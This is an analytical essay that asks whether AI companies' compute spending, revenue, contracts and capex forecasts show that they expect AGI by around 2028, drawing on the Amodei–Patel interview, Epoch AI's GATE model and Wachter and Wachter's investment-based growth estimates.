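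The highest estimate is from the consultancy Bain, which calculates, according to Dubach, that AI spending needs $2 trillion of revenue to break even. Bain's most aggressive adoption scenario yields $1.2 trillion. A break-even figure that high is reasonable if the building continues. Goldman expects the five companies' capex to reach $1.4 trillion in 2028. If they kept spending that much every year and the equipment lost 25% of its value annually, their capital would level off at $5.6 trillion. It would have to earn $2.2 trillion a year, or about 4.5% of world wages.

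The figure of less than 1% of world wages is correct for a trillion dollars spent once, but it is much too low for companies that plan to spend a trillion or more every year.

### What customers already pay

OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue has grown extremely fast. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), counted $100 billion of combined annualised revenue by July, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives $105 billion for August, up from $30 billion at the start of 2026. The combined figure had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. You and Bye suggest that coding agents, which became much more useful in late 2025, may explain the acceleration.

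By late November, Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $81 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. OpenAI's was about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). EconoTimes names no source for this, but if it is right, the two companies' combined revenue grew by about 25% in the four months from the end of July. At that pace it would double in a year, which is still very fast but much slower than in the first half of 2026.

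OpenAI and Anthropic count their sales differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that when a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Anthropic's AI, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. OpenAI's annualized revenue in September would have been about $70 billion on Anthropic's method, so the two companies' combined November figure is roughly $130 billion as reported and $150 billion on Anthropic's method.

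Other companies sell AI too. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year. Adding the laboratories' revenue to the cloud companies' would overstate demand, because the laboratories pay much of their revenue to those same companies. If a user pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $58 of that for compute, the two companies record $158 of revenue, but the user has spent only $100. An accurate measure of demand would count what users pay the laboratories, plus only what customers other than the laboratories pay cloud companies for AI services.

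Some of the money that laboratories pay for compute doesn't come from users. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That equals about 80% of OpenAI's own quarterly revenue, which is about $12.5 billion at a rate of $50 billion a year. OpenAI also has to pay Oracle, Amazon and its staff, and its investors cover the shortfall. Microsoft's sales to OpenAI therefore partly reflect investors' expectations about future customers.

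Anthropic is much better evidence of present demand. Its revenue rose from about 0.7 times its compute costs in the last quarter of 2025 to more than twice those costs by the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The ratio fell to 1.72 in the third quarter, mainly because Anthropic bought expensive short-term compute. Sacra notes that these costs cover more than serving customers' requests. So customers are already paying for all of Anthropic's compute, including the part it uses for research.

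Tully reports that 11,900 businesses now each bring Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of the company's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also estimates that 5–7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its rules, so it may have to give up some of that revenue.

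Many of Microsoft's customers are using AI for routine office work. Microsoft had more than 30 million paid subscriptions to its Copilot assistant in July. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff after a trial in which, according to Microsoft, it saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day. The number of Copilot customers paying by usage grew by more than 75% in the third quarter, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), though from a low base, since Microsoft introduced some of these charges only in the summer.

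### Cloud growth and the order backlog

The cloud companies reported in October that, in the year to the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew by 39% at Amazon's cloud division, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Amazon's cloud division had an operating margin of 38.7%, and Google Cloud's margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2%. These margins are after depreciation, so revenue is covering the cost of the equipment already in use, provided it lasts as long as the companies assume.

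Cloud companies also publish their backlogs, the value of work that customers have signed for but not yet received. Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion at the end of September (Microsoft, *FY27 Q1*), and Oracle's was $664 billion earlier that month (Moadel, 2026, *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B*). The next table compares these backlogs with contracts from OpenAI and Anthropic, using AIStockWire's count and Anthropic's minimum payments.

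| Company | Backlog, $ billions | Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, $ billions | Contracts as a share of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 677 | 295 | 44% |
| Oracle | 664 | 300 | 45% |
| Amazon | 578 | 248 | 43% |
| Google | 561 | 121 | 22% |
| Total | 2,480 | 964 | 39% |

The shares are rough and probably somewhat too high, because the laboratories have already used part of what they signed for. Based on Microsoft's own figures, OpenAI accounted for at least 32% of Microsoft's backlog in June. The backlog grew 84% over the year, but only 25% without OpenAI. The 32% assumes that OpenAI contributed nothing the year before, and any earlier contribution would make its share higher.

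Two companies therefore account for about a third of nearly $2.5 trillion in orders. That still leaves around $1.5 trillion or more from other customers, though not all of it is for AI. Microsoft reported that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than the leading laboratories, but that revenue includes office software subscriptions.

A backlog also covers several years. Google expects to deliver just over 55% of its backlog within 24 months, an average of about $154 billion a year. Google Cloud's revenue is already running at $123 billion a year. The signed contracts are enough for revenue to grow by about a quarter, but it would take many new orders for revenue to keep doubling.

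Investors seem to worry about this dependence. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, not the $70 billion in earlier reports. Only the accounting method differed, but CoreWeave's shares fell 8% during that day, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026). Share prices can fall on a given day for other reasons, but all three companies sell to OpenAI or depend on others that do.

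Anthropic's relationship with its suppliers creates a similar risk. PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest investors and its largest revenue counterparties. If either pulled back, Anthropic could lose sales and funding at once, and would then have less money to spend on Amazon's and Google's chips.

### How much growth the plans assume

Current demand supports some laboratories' plans much better than others. Anthropic's obligations average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. To keep its revenue at 1.72 times its compute costs, it would need to earn about $200 billion a year, 2.5 times what it earns now. A company that has grown ninefold in eleven months could expect that much growth without expecting AGI.

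OpenAI plans to spend an average of $171 billion a year on compute. At the same ratio of revenue to compute spending, it would need about $294 billion of revenue, nearly six times its current rate. To reach that, OpenAI would have to attract many more customers or sell them something much more valuable. That might happen, but its recent shortfall makes the plan harder to explain by demand alone.

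Coding can't provide all the growth. Employing America's software developers costs roughly $450 billion a year. If AI replaced all of them and the companies selling it kept a third of the savings, those companies would earn $150 billion a year, about what OpenAI and Anthropic already take in worldwide from all their products. Raising $1.15 trillion from users at the same one-third share would require savings of about $3.5 trillion, or 7% of world wages. AI would have to be useful in a wide range of jobs, but it wouldn't have to do most of them as well as people.

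A one-third share is also optimistic. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best ones and much cheaper. If they stay that close, customers could gain enormously from AI while the companies that built the data centres earn very little. Some AI revenue may replace money the same companies were already making. Google's search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first, and Chittum reports that investors fear AI is taking business from it.

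### Which revenue paths would fit

The table starts from a market of $200 billion at the end of 2026 and applies four constant growth rates.

| Yearly growth | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 | 2030 revenue as a share of world wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $240 billion | $288 billion | $346 billion | $415 billion | 0.8% |
| 50% | $300 billion | $450 billion | $675 billion | $1.0 trillion | 2% |
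| 100% | $400 billion | $800 billion | $1.6 trillion | $3.2 trillion | 6% |
| 200% | $600 billion | $1.8 trillion | $5.4 trillion | $16.2 trillion | 32% |

Revenue that doubles in both 2027 and 2028 and then slows would fit ordinary demand best. Users would be spending about $800 billion a year by the end of 2028, close to Goldman's figure for strong returns. That spending could come from AI that helps with many jobs. If revenue grew only 50% a year, it would not reach $1 trillion until the end of 2030, when equipment bought in 2027 would have lost more than half its value. The builders might cover their costs but would probably not earn the 15% return.

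You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have not yet adopted AI. They think AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry if OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed $300 billion a year by August 2027 and progress then stopped. Such growth would be good evidence that the data centres can pay for themselves without AGI.

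Demand that grew 200% a year could not remain ordinary for long. By the end of 2029 users would be paying $5.4 trillion, and if that were a third of what AI saved them, their savings would equal about a third of all wages. AI would be doing so much of the world's work that the difference from AGI would hardly matter. A company that builds for this growth is relying on something close to AGI, even if its executives talk only about customer demand.

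Ordinary demand would also fail to explain the spending if revenue grew by only 20% a year and the companies kept spending more anyway. New contracts would be better evidence of this than capex, which lags decisions. If the cloud companies signed contracts for much more capacity in 2028 after two years of weak sales, they would have to be expecting a much better product or trying to keep up with a rival.

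## How much a company would spend if it expected AGI soon

If a company expected to have AGI within two years, and to collect even a few per cent of the world's $50 trillion in yearly wages, it could apparently justify ordering trillions of dollars of compute. No company has placed such an order, so either the leaders who predict AGI are less sure than they sound, or a confident company has good reasons to hold back.

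In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, asked Amodei which it was. Anthropic was a good company to ask about because Amodei predicts early dates for AGI, yet says Anthropic buys compute more carefully than its rivals.

### Why Amodei doesn't order trillions of dollars of compute

Amodei predicts a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning many copies of an AI as capable as a Nobel laureate. He told Patel he was 90% sure it would arrive within ten years. He also had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take only one to two years, or perhaps one to three. Patel replied that such an AI would be worth trillions of dollars, so anyone who expected it should want the biggest data centre they could get. He said caution seemed to make more sense for someone who expected it later.

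Amodei answered that he was confident about when the AI would exist but much less confident about when customers would pay for it. Revenue in the trillions might follow one or two years later, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. An AI might quickly discover cures for many diseases, for example, but companies would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the drugs.

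This uncertainty is expensive because a data centre takes one or two years to build or reserve. Early in 2026, Anthropic had to decide how much compute it would need in 2027. Its annualised revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To be ready for that, Anthropic would have to buy $1 trillion of compute a year, and Amodei put the full commitment at $5 trillion over five years. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would be only $250 billion by the end of 2027, a quarter of the first year's bill.

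Patel objected that a company with a country of geniuses wouldn't need to wait for slow customers, because the AIs could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would bring much more than $300 billion would. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei granted there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

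They also disagreed about profit. Anthropic had told investors that it planned to be profitable from 2028, which is about when Amodei expects the geniuses. Patel thought that was exactly when the company should reinvest everything. Amodei replied with a simplified example in which a laboratory pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research, so it makes a $50 billion profit. If fewer customers come, more of the compute goes to research and the profit disappears. In Amodei's view, then, profit mostly shows whether a company predicted demand correctly. He saw little reason to raise the research share deliberately, since going from 50% to 70% gives researchers only 1.4 times as much compute. Patel answered that an extra genius could be worth a lot even with diminishing returns.

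Patel concluded that Amodei's plans would also make sense for someone who thought AI was ten years away from producing trillions of dollars in value. Amodei rejected this and said he found it hard to imagine that revenue wouldn't reach the trillions before 2030. That forecast is demanding, because the whole generative AI market would have to slightly more than double every year to reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029.

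Anthropic's revenue has since followed the steep curve more closely than Amodei was willing to bet it would. It reached an annualised $81 billion by late November, not far from $100 billion, and the company ran short of compute. Nick Patience, in a note on Anthropic's stock-market listing, cites a survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude had hit usage limits that slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% of those using ChatGPT.

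Anthropic filled part of the gap with $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter. Even if it paid twice the long-term price, which is only a guess, the extra cost would have been $2.5 billion, or 15% of the quarter's revenue. Anthropic could easily survive that mistake, but it could not have survived a trillion-dollar bill with $250 billion of revenue.

### Whether the industry is building what Amodei projected

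Patel's strongest point was that even the latest date in Amodei's range, 2029, seemed to require about $10 trillion of compute by then. Amodei answered with a projection for the whole industry. He estimated that it was building 10–15 GW in 2026, that this would roughly triple each year, and that each gigawatt would cost $10–15 billion a year. The table shows the resulting annual costs, along with construction costs based on Epoch AI's typical $30–44 billion per gigawatt.

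| Year | Capacity built, in Amodei's projection | Yearly cost of that capacity | Cost of building it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 GW | $100–225 billion | $300–660 billion |
| 2027 | 30–40 GW | $300–600 billion | $0.9–1.8 trillion |
| 2028 | 100 GW | $1.0–1.5 trillion | $3.0–4.4 trillion |
| 2029 | 300 GW | $3.0–4.5 trillion | $9–13 trillion |

Amodei said the cost would reach multiple trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029, and his arithmetic does give that result for 2029. If his gigawatt figures are for capacity added each year, companies will also still be paying for capacity built earlier, which raises the 2029 cost to between $4.4 trillion and $6.8 trillion.

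His price is reasonable too. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave almost the same range in an interview with Patel (no relation), *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026). On construction costs, Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) reported that investors were raising about $35 billion to give Anthropic just over 1 GW, which is within Epoch AI's range.

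The last column is the problem, because building 300 GW in one year would cost at least 28% of US GDP. Customers would also have to pay trillions of dollars a year for this capacity to be financially viable, so the projection already depends on AI doing a large part of the world's work by 2029.

Expected spending is enough to meet Amodei's projections for 2026 and 2027, but not for 2028. The nine cloud companies that TrendForce tracks expect to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, which would cover his projections for those years even if a good part of the money isn't for AI. For 2028, Dylan Patel expects industry capex of more than $2 trillion. At Epoch AI's prices, $2 trillion would build 45–67 GW, around half of the 100 GW Amodei projects.

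Spending on AI is large enough to be consistent with AGI arriving soon, at least by the standards of people who have predicted that it will. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a well-known scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, assumed that annual spending on AI data centres would rise from $110 billion to $1 trillion by the last year it covered. The industry has roughly reached that level.

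Dwarkesh Patel objected that an industry total doesn't show what one company believes. He supposed that Anthropic might have 10 GW by 2027 or 2028, at a cost of about $100 billion a year, and Amodei said such numbers were too small. Parekh, citing reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. By those figures, Patel's guess was about right for 2027 and too low for 2028.

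Those figures also show growth slowing from 3.6-fold in 2026 to less than twofold in each of the next two years. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that, until now, spending on compute has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic can still order more compute for 2028, so part of the slowdown may disappear. But its contracts so far don't look like those of a company that expects the fastest growth to begin in 2028.

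Dylan Patel says the labs forecast spending trillions of dollars a year towards the end of the decade. Their known contracts are far smaller. Anthropic's come to about $117 billion a year through 2030, and Moerdler's estimate for OpenAI peaks at $184 billion in 2031.

### How confident a company has to be

Amodei's argument about bankruptcy can be written as a simple decision. A laboratory is considering an order much larger than its present business can support. If revenue from AGI comes on time, the large order earns G more than a cautious order would. If the revenue comes a year late, the large order loses L. When p is the chance that the revenue is on time:

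expected gain = p × G − (1 − p) × L

The order is worth placing only if this is above zero, which means:

p > L/(G + L)

If L is four times G, the laboratory needs to be more than 80% confident that AGI revenue will arrive on time to justify the order. At 70% confidence, the order has an expected result of 0.7G − 0.3 × 4G, a loss of half of G. The laboratory therefore orders less, even though it thinks the revenue will probably arrive on time.

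Amodei's figures give a similar answer. In his example, a laboratory's profit is half of its compute bill, so a $1 trillion order would earn $500 billion in its first year. Suppose that rivals then catch up and the profit ends. If the revenue is late, the company fails and its shareholders lose everything, which for Anthropic is about $1.5 trillion, based on the listing value in Patience. The loss is three times the gain, so the company needs to be 75% confident that the revenue will arrive on time.

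Amodei gave about even odds that the technology would arrive within two or three years. If he also saw a 60% chance that the revenue would then follow quickly enough, the chance of both would be 30%. He could therefore sincerely hold one of the boldest forecasts in the industry and still be right to refuse the order.

The threshold is much lower for a company that can afford the loss. Alphabet could use many surplus chips in its own products, and if that kept its loss to a quarter of the gain, it would need only 20% confidence. In February, when Amodei was defending his cautious spending, Amazon planned $200 billion of capex for the year, while Anthropic's announced plan for American data centres was $50 billion (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). Ranking the two companies by planned spending would have put Anthropic second, even though it is known for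 predicting early AGI.

A company with little to lose has a low threshold as well. Shareholders in a laboratory worth $50 billion can't lose more than $50 billion, so the same $500 billion gain would tempt them at a 9% chance. Lenders and suppliers would bear the rest of the loss, so they have good reason to refuse or demand guarantees. A small company's spending therefore depends on what its lenders believe.

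*The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described growing fear among those lenders in October. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) used Anthropic as a case study to argue that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Both may be right, but about different companies. Anthropic raised about $81 billion from its listing, according to Patience, while the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out chips, yield around 15%. At that borrowing cost, a supplier might stop building even if it expected AGI soon.

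The size of L also depends on what a laboratory could get for compute it doesn't need. If only one laboratory has ordered too much, it can rent its chips to a competitor, as SpaceX does now. If AGI is late for everyone, all the laboratories will have spare chips at once and rents will fall. An order based on an early date for AGI is therefore riskier than one based on a company's forecast of its own sales.

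A company can also commit in stages, rather than choosing between a large order and a cautious one as the model has assumed so far. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) says that Anthropic secures some of its data-centre space early and orders the chips later, when it is more certain of its needs. Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt includes only $14 billion for things other than computing hardware. If the possible loss shrinks in proportion, a laboratory that starts with the building cuts L from 4G to about 1.3G. The threshold then drops from 80% to 56%, so the laboratory that was 70% confident goes ahead. This works only if it can get the chips later at a price that doesn't use up the gain.

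Some companies may buy as much compute as they could still pay for in a bad year, rather than weighing gains against losses. Amodei described roughly this rule in December 2025. Two companies with the same bad-year forecast would then buy the same amount, even if one gave AGI by 2028 a 70% chance and the other 20%. Outsiders could infer from the purchases how bad a year each company was preparing for, but nothing else about its AGI timeline. Strong sales would also raise the bad-year forecast, so such a company would order more compute after a good year even if it had not changed its mind about AGI.

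### What the GATE model recommends

Patel's question can also be asked about the world as a whole. Epoch AI built a model for this, *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Its calculation runs in a loop:

1. Money buys chips and pays for research, which together increase effective compute.
2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people are now paid for, and lets more copies of it work at once.
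3. The economy produces more, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to give a typical household the most valuable stream of consumption over time. Expanding quickly costs extra, and tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest of the economy.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the best investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, under its model's standard settings. That is 26 times what the nine cloud companies plan to spend in 2026. The figure is this large mainly because wages are so large. If spending $25 trillion let AI do all paid work, worth $50 trillion a year, one year sooner, the investment could return twice its cost.

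In the standard version of the model, the planner knows in advance how much compute each step of automation will take, and enough compute can automate any task. Potlogea and Ho also tried a version in which the planner sees a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and investors capture only a small part of the benefit of AI research. With both changes, investment fell to about 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion.

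In this model, even an investor who thinks AI has a 50% chance of stalling should spend about 16 times as much as the cloud companies do. By that standard, current spending is far too low for both a confident believer and a half-convinced one, so the model is a poor tool for working out how confident the companies are.

The planner's optimal spending is a poor guide to what a company should spend. Investing too early can bankrupt a company, while for the world it means lower consumption for a year or two. The planner also counts benefits to everyone, while a company counts only what its customers pay. The model leaves out competition between firms, which could push companies to spend more than the planner would want. It also leaves out shortages of training data and the robots that AI would need for physical work.

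Some of the model's other results are hard to believe. With the standard settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, advises against treating the model's results as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason for the gap between investment in the model and actual investment. They mention possible future taxes and regulation, and say investors may see something the model leaves out. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little, but until someone explains a gap this large, it is at least as good a reason to doubt the model.

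But the gap is closing. In March 2025 Epoch AI said that investing 10% of world output would be about 50 times the current level, which implies a level of about 0.2% at the time. The nine companies' capital spending for 2026 is about 0.9% of world output, though not all of it is for AI.

GATE is more useful for showing the order in which spending and revenue grow. Its planner spends heavily while AI still earns little, because the spending is meant to bring automation sooner. A company that thought the same way would buy compute well ahead of its sales. Anthropic has been doing roughly the opposite, as its sales have outgrown its compute.

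### What the timing of the spending shows

The parts of a data centre last for different lengths of time, which gives some clues about when a buyer expects revenue. If chips lose 25% of their value each year, a chip installed at the start of 2027 will have lost 68% of its value by the end of 2030. Someone who expected little demand before AGI arrived in the 2030s would be foolish to buy it now. Heavy spending on chips therefore shows that a company expects good revenue this decade, but that revenue could come from ordinary customers. Land, buildings and power connections last longer, so they would still be useful if AGI arrived later.

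Better models let old chips earn more. Dylan Patel says Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 million a year per megawatt, on compute that costs $10–15 million. A company that expected AGI in 2028 would expect chips to become even more valuable then, so it should want to fix the price of its 2028–2032 compute today. A long chip lease is only weak evidence of that belief, because multi-year contracts are also cheaper than short ones.

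The length of a property lease, a power contract or a bond is weaker evidence of when a company expects AGI. A landlord who borrows for 20 years wants a tenant for 20 years, whatever the tenant thinks about AGI. A company might sell a 30-year bond because it expects AGI in 2028 to make the debt easy to repay, or because it expects steady growth and its buildings will last that long. Alphabet's long commitments also serve businesses that have nothing to do with AGI.

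A buyer's freedom to leave its contracts is more revealing. Of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic expected to pay in the year to September 2027, only $4.3 billion, or 6%, was cancellable or conditional, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The share was about 25% for later payments. A company that was sure it would need enormous capacity in 2028 would try to make the later contracts as firm as the early ones.

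However, many of the conditions concern the supplier. Patience notes that up to $44.6 billion of compute from the cloud company Nscale depends on financing that has not yet been found. Anthropic may want that capacity very much and still be unable to make the contract firmer.

Anthropic's most flexible large purchase is the compute it rents from SpaceX under two agreements, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the compute is delivered. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice from early 2027. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop this compute first, once cheaper capacity is ready. If Anthropic keeps paying for it after that, it will be buying more compute than it had planned for.

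### Oracle's forecast of lower spending

Oracle has given the clearest public forecast of when its own capex will fall. On 28 October 2026 it told investors that capex would peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall the year after, according to 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026). Oracle's financial year ends in May, so the fall would begin around June 2028. By then it expects to have more than 10 GW of data-centre capacity. Its capex was $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026, and managers reportedly expect $90–95 billion this financial year.

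Oracle's largest AI customer, OpenAI, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If Oracle expected this to happen on time and make compute far more valuable, it would probably not plan to start building less in June 2028. Oracle also forecasts steady revenue growth of about 36% a year, from more than $90 billion this financial year to more than $225 billion in 2030. It has not changed the 2030 target since October 2025, despite a year of rapid progress in AI.

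Oracle's forecast has simpler explanations, though. Its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion last year, and its shares had lost about a third of their value in 2026. Reuters' *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive in second half of fiscal 2028* (2026) reports that Oracle also promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional capital through its 2030 financial year. Its shares rose almost 11% that day.

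Alphabet reported its results on the same day and said its capex would increase sharply in 2027. Its shares fell by more than 9% in late trading (罗, 2026, *Alphabet盘后跌超9%*), although its sales and profit had also disappointed investors. When shareholders are this nervous, a company has a reason to promise lower spending no matter when it expects AGI. Oracle can also easily change a forecast about 2028. Its plan is modest evidence that one large supplier expects steady growth, but we can learn little from it about what OpenAI expects.

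### How a believer in AGI by 2028 would spend differently

A company that expects AGI by 2028 and one that expects steady growth would both build a great deal in 2026 and 2027. Their plans should differ more in what they order for 2028 and later, and in how they use it.

| What to watch | Believer in AGI by 2028 | Believer in steady growth | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for 2028 and 2029 | Orders grow much faster than sales | Orders follow customers' contracts | Anthropic's planned capacity grows less than twofold in 2028 |
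| Capex after 2028 | Keeps rising steeply | Levels off as the company fills its orders | Oracle expects a fall |
| Exit rights | Gives them up to secure capacity for 2028 | Keeps them for later years | Anthropic's later contracts are less firm, partly because of suppliers |
| Use of compute | Moves it to research, even at the cost of sales | Uses most new compute for customers | Dylan Patel describes a shift towards research |
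| Profit in 2028 | Reinvests it all | Keeps some | Anthropic planned in February to be profitable from 2028 |

Most of the evidence in the last column fits steady growth better. The exception is the shift towards research, because a company that gives up sales to do more research must expect the research to be worth more than the lost sales. It could expect this without expecting AGI, since it also needs research to keep its next model ahead of its rivals'.

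The most convincing sign that a laboratory expects AGI by 2028 would be an order for computing capacity that year that it could not pay for without AGI, could not cancel and had not persuaded anyone else to guarantee. No laboratory has disclosed such an order. The lack of one is much weaker evidence than an order would be, because most laboratories that expect AGI by 2028 would also refuse to risk the company on a date. Suppose that 10% of the laboratories that expect AGI by 2028 would place such an order, compared with 1% of those that don't. Seeing an order would multiply the odds that a laboratory expects AGI by 2028 by ten. Not seeing one would multiply those odds by 0.91, lowering a 50% probability to 48%.

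## What economists infer from investment data and market prices

One company's contracts reveal little about when its leaders expect AGI, so some economists instead use the largest builders' combined capex to calculate how productive AI must be for the spending to pay off. Another approach is to study bond and share prices, because investors lose money if they misjudge the future and most of them don't run data centres that need customers.

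### How Wachter and Wachter get from spending to growth

Wachter and Wachter assume that companies keep investing until the last dollar just breaks even, after a required return of 15% a year. If companies then invest far more than before, each dollar must be able to earn more than before. In their model, an industry's output depends on its productivity and its capital:

output = productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)

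Each extra dollar of capital adds less than the one before it. When productivity doubles, so does the amount of capital at which the last dollar breaks even. An economist who knows how much more capital companies want can therefore work out how much their productivity has risen. The calculation takes four steps:

1. The five largest American builders invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this only replaced worn-out equipment, and that equipment loses 25% of its value a year. The companies' starting capital was therefore $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion.
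2. By the paper's figures, the same companies will invest $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027.
3. Suppose productivity has risen by a factor of x, so the companies want x times as much capital. They buy all the extra capital in the first year, along with the usual replacements, and then replace a quarter of the larger total in each of the next three years. That costs $620 billion × (1.75x − 0.75).
4. This equals $2,452 billion if x = (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 = 2.69.

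So the spending breaks even only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold, a jump that Wachter and Wachter call a boom. The sector made up only 3.1% of the economy beforehand, so one boom adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. That is still far more than some economists expect. They cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu, who looked at which work tasks AI could improve and concluded that AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

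### What the paper assumes about further booms

Wachter and Wachter then allow for more booms of the same size. They assume a 50% chance of one in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030, based on conditions in 2028 and 2029.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI sector's share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% |
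| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% |

The probability-weighted average of these outcomes is about 26% in extra GDP. Only 5.4 points of that come from the spending data, and the other 20 or so come from the assumed 50% chances. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty about whether a boom happens. They justify this by citing industry forecasts, Metaculus and a survey of AI researchers. AGI forecasts are therefore an input to the paper, so citing its higher scenarios as independent support for those forecasts would be circular.

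In the model, companies are spending to catch up with a productivity boom that happened before 2024, not to prepare for AGI. They don't foresee that another boom becomes more likely from 2028. Wachter and Wachter admit that this is unrealistic. If companies did foresee further booms, some of their spending would be preparation, and the boom so far would be smaller than 2.7-fold.

Under the paper's formula, a 2.7-fold rise that has already happened, a 50% chance of a 4.9-fold rise next year and a 10% chance of a 33-fold rise all justify the same amount of capital. A company with good products today, one that expects a breakthrough and one making a long-odds bet on AGI could therefore all build the same data centres.

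Even the "singularity" scenario falls short of what Amodei expects. Wachter and Wachter interpret his "country of geniuses" as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is about 22 times the AI sector's output at the end of 2027. Reaching it would take three more booms, one more than the "singularity" scenario includes. The spending data alone support an AI sector that makes up 8% of the economy.

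### How well the calculation holds up

The estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027 makes up 44% of the investment in the calculation. If 2027 spending stayed at the $755 billion that the paper uses for 2026, though, the productivity factor would fall only from 2.7 to 2.4. Assuming that equipment loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25% lowers the factor to 2.2.

The same formula gives results that vary much more for individual companies: 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. If all five were responding to the same improvement in technology, the factors should be closer together. The differences partly reflect each company's starting point. Amazon's $64 billion of capex in 2022 included warehouses, while Oracle spent only $5 billion, so a few large contracts were enough to multiply its investment many times.

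The paper also mistakes a yearly cost for a construction cost. It converts dollars into gigawatts at $12.5 billion each, citing Amodei's range of $10–15 billion, which was a cost per year. At that price, the capital in the singularity scenario would buy about 1,000 GW, which the paper compares with Musk's forecasts. At Epoch AI's construction costs, it would buy only 290–430 GW. The GDP results don't change, because Wachter and Wachter calculate them from dollars.

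The other mistake is in the introduction, which gives growth of about 40 percentage points for the singularity scenario, while the abstract gives 58. The tables support 58. In that scenario the economy outside the AI sector stays the same size, but its share of total output falls from 96.9% to 61.3%, so total output must be 0.969/0.613 = 1.58 times as large. The 40 is probably the AI sector's 38.7% share of output, mislabelled as growth.

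A bubble would be a more serious problem, because if managers are wrong about what customers will pay for, the factor of 2.7 measures their optimism rather than a real gain in productivity. A winner-take-all race would also invalidate the inference, because companies would be spending partly to take business from one another. Wachter and Wachter respond with the company-by-company results, which assume that each firm expects to be the only survivor. But those results still attribute all of a company's extra spending to better technology.

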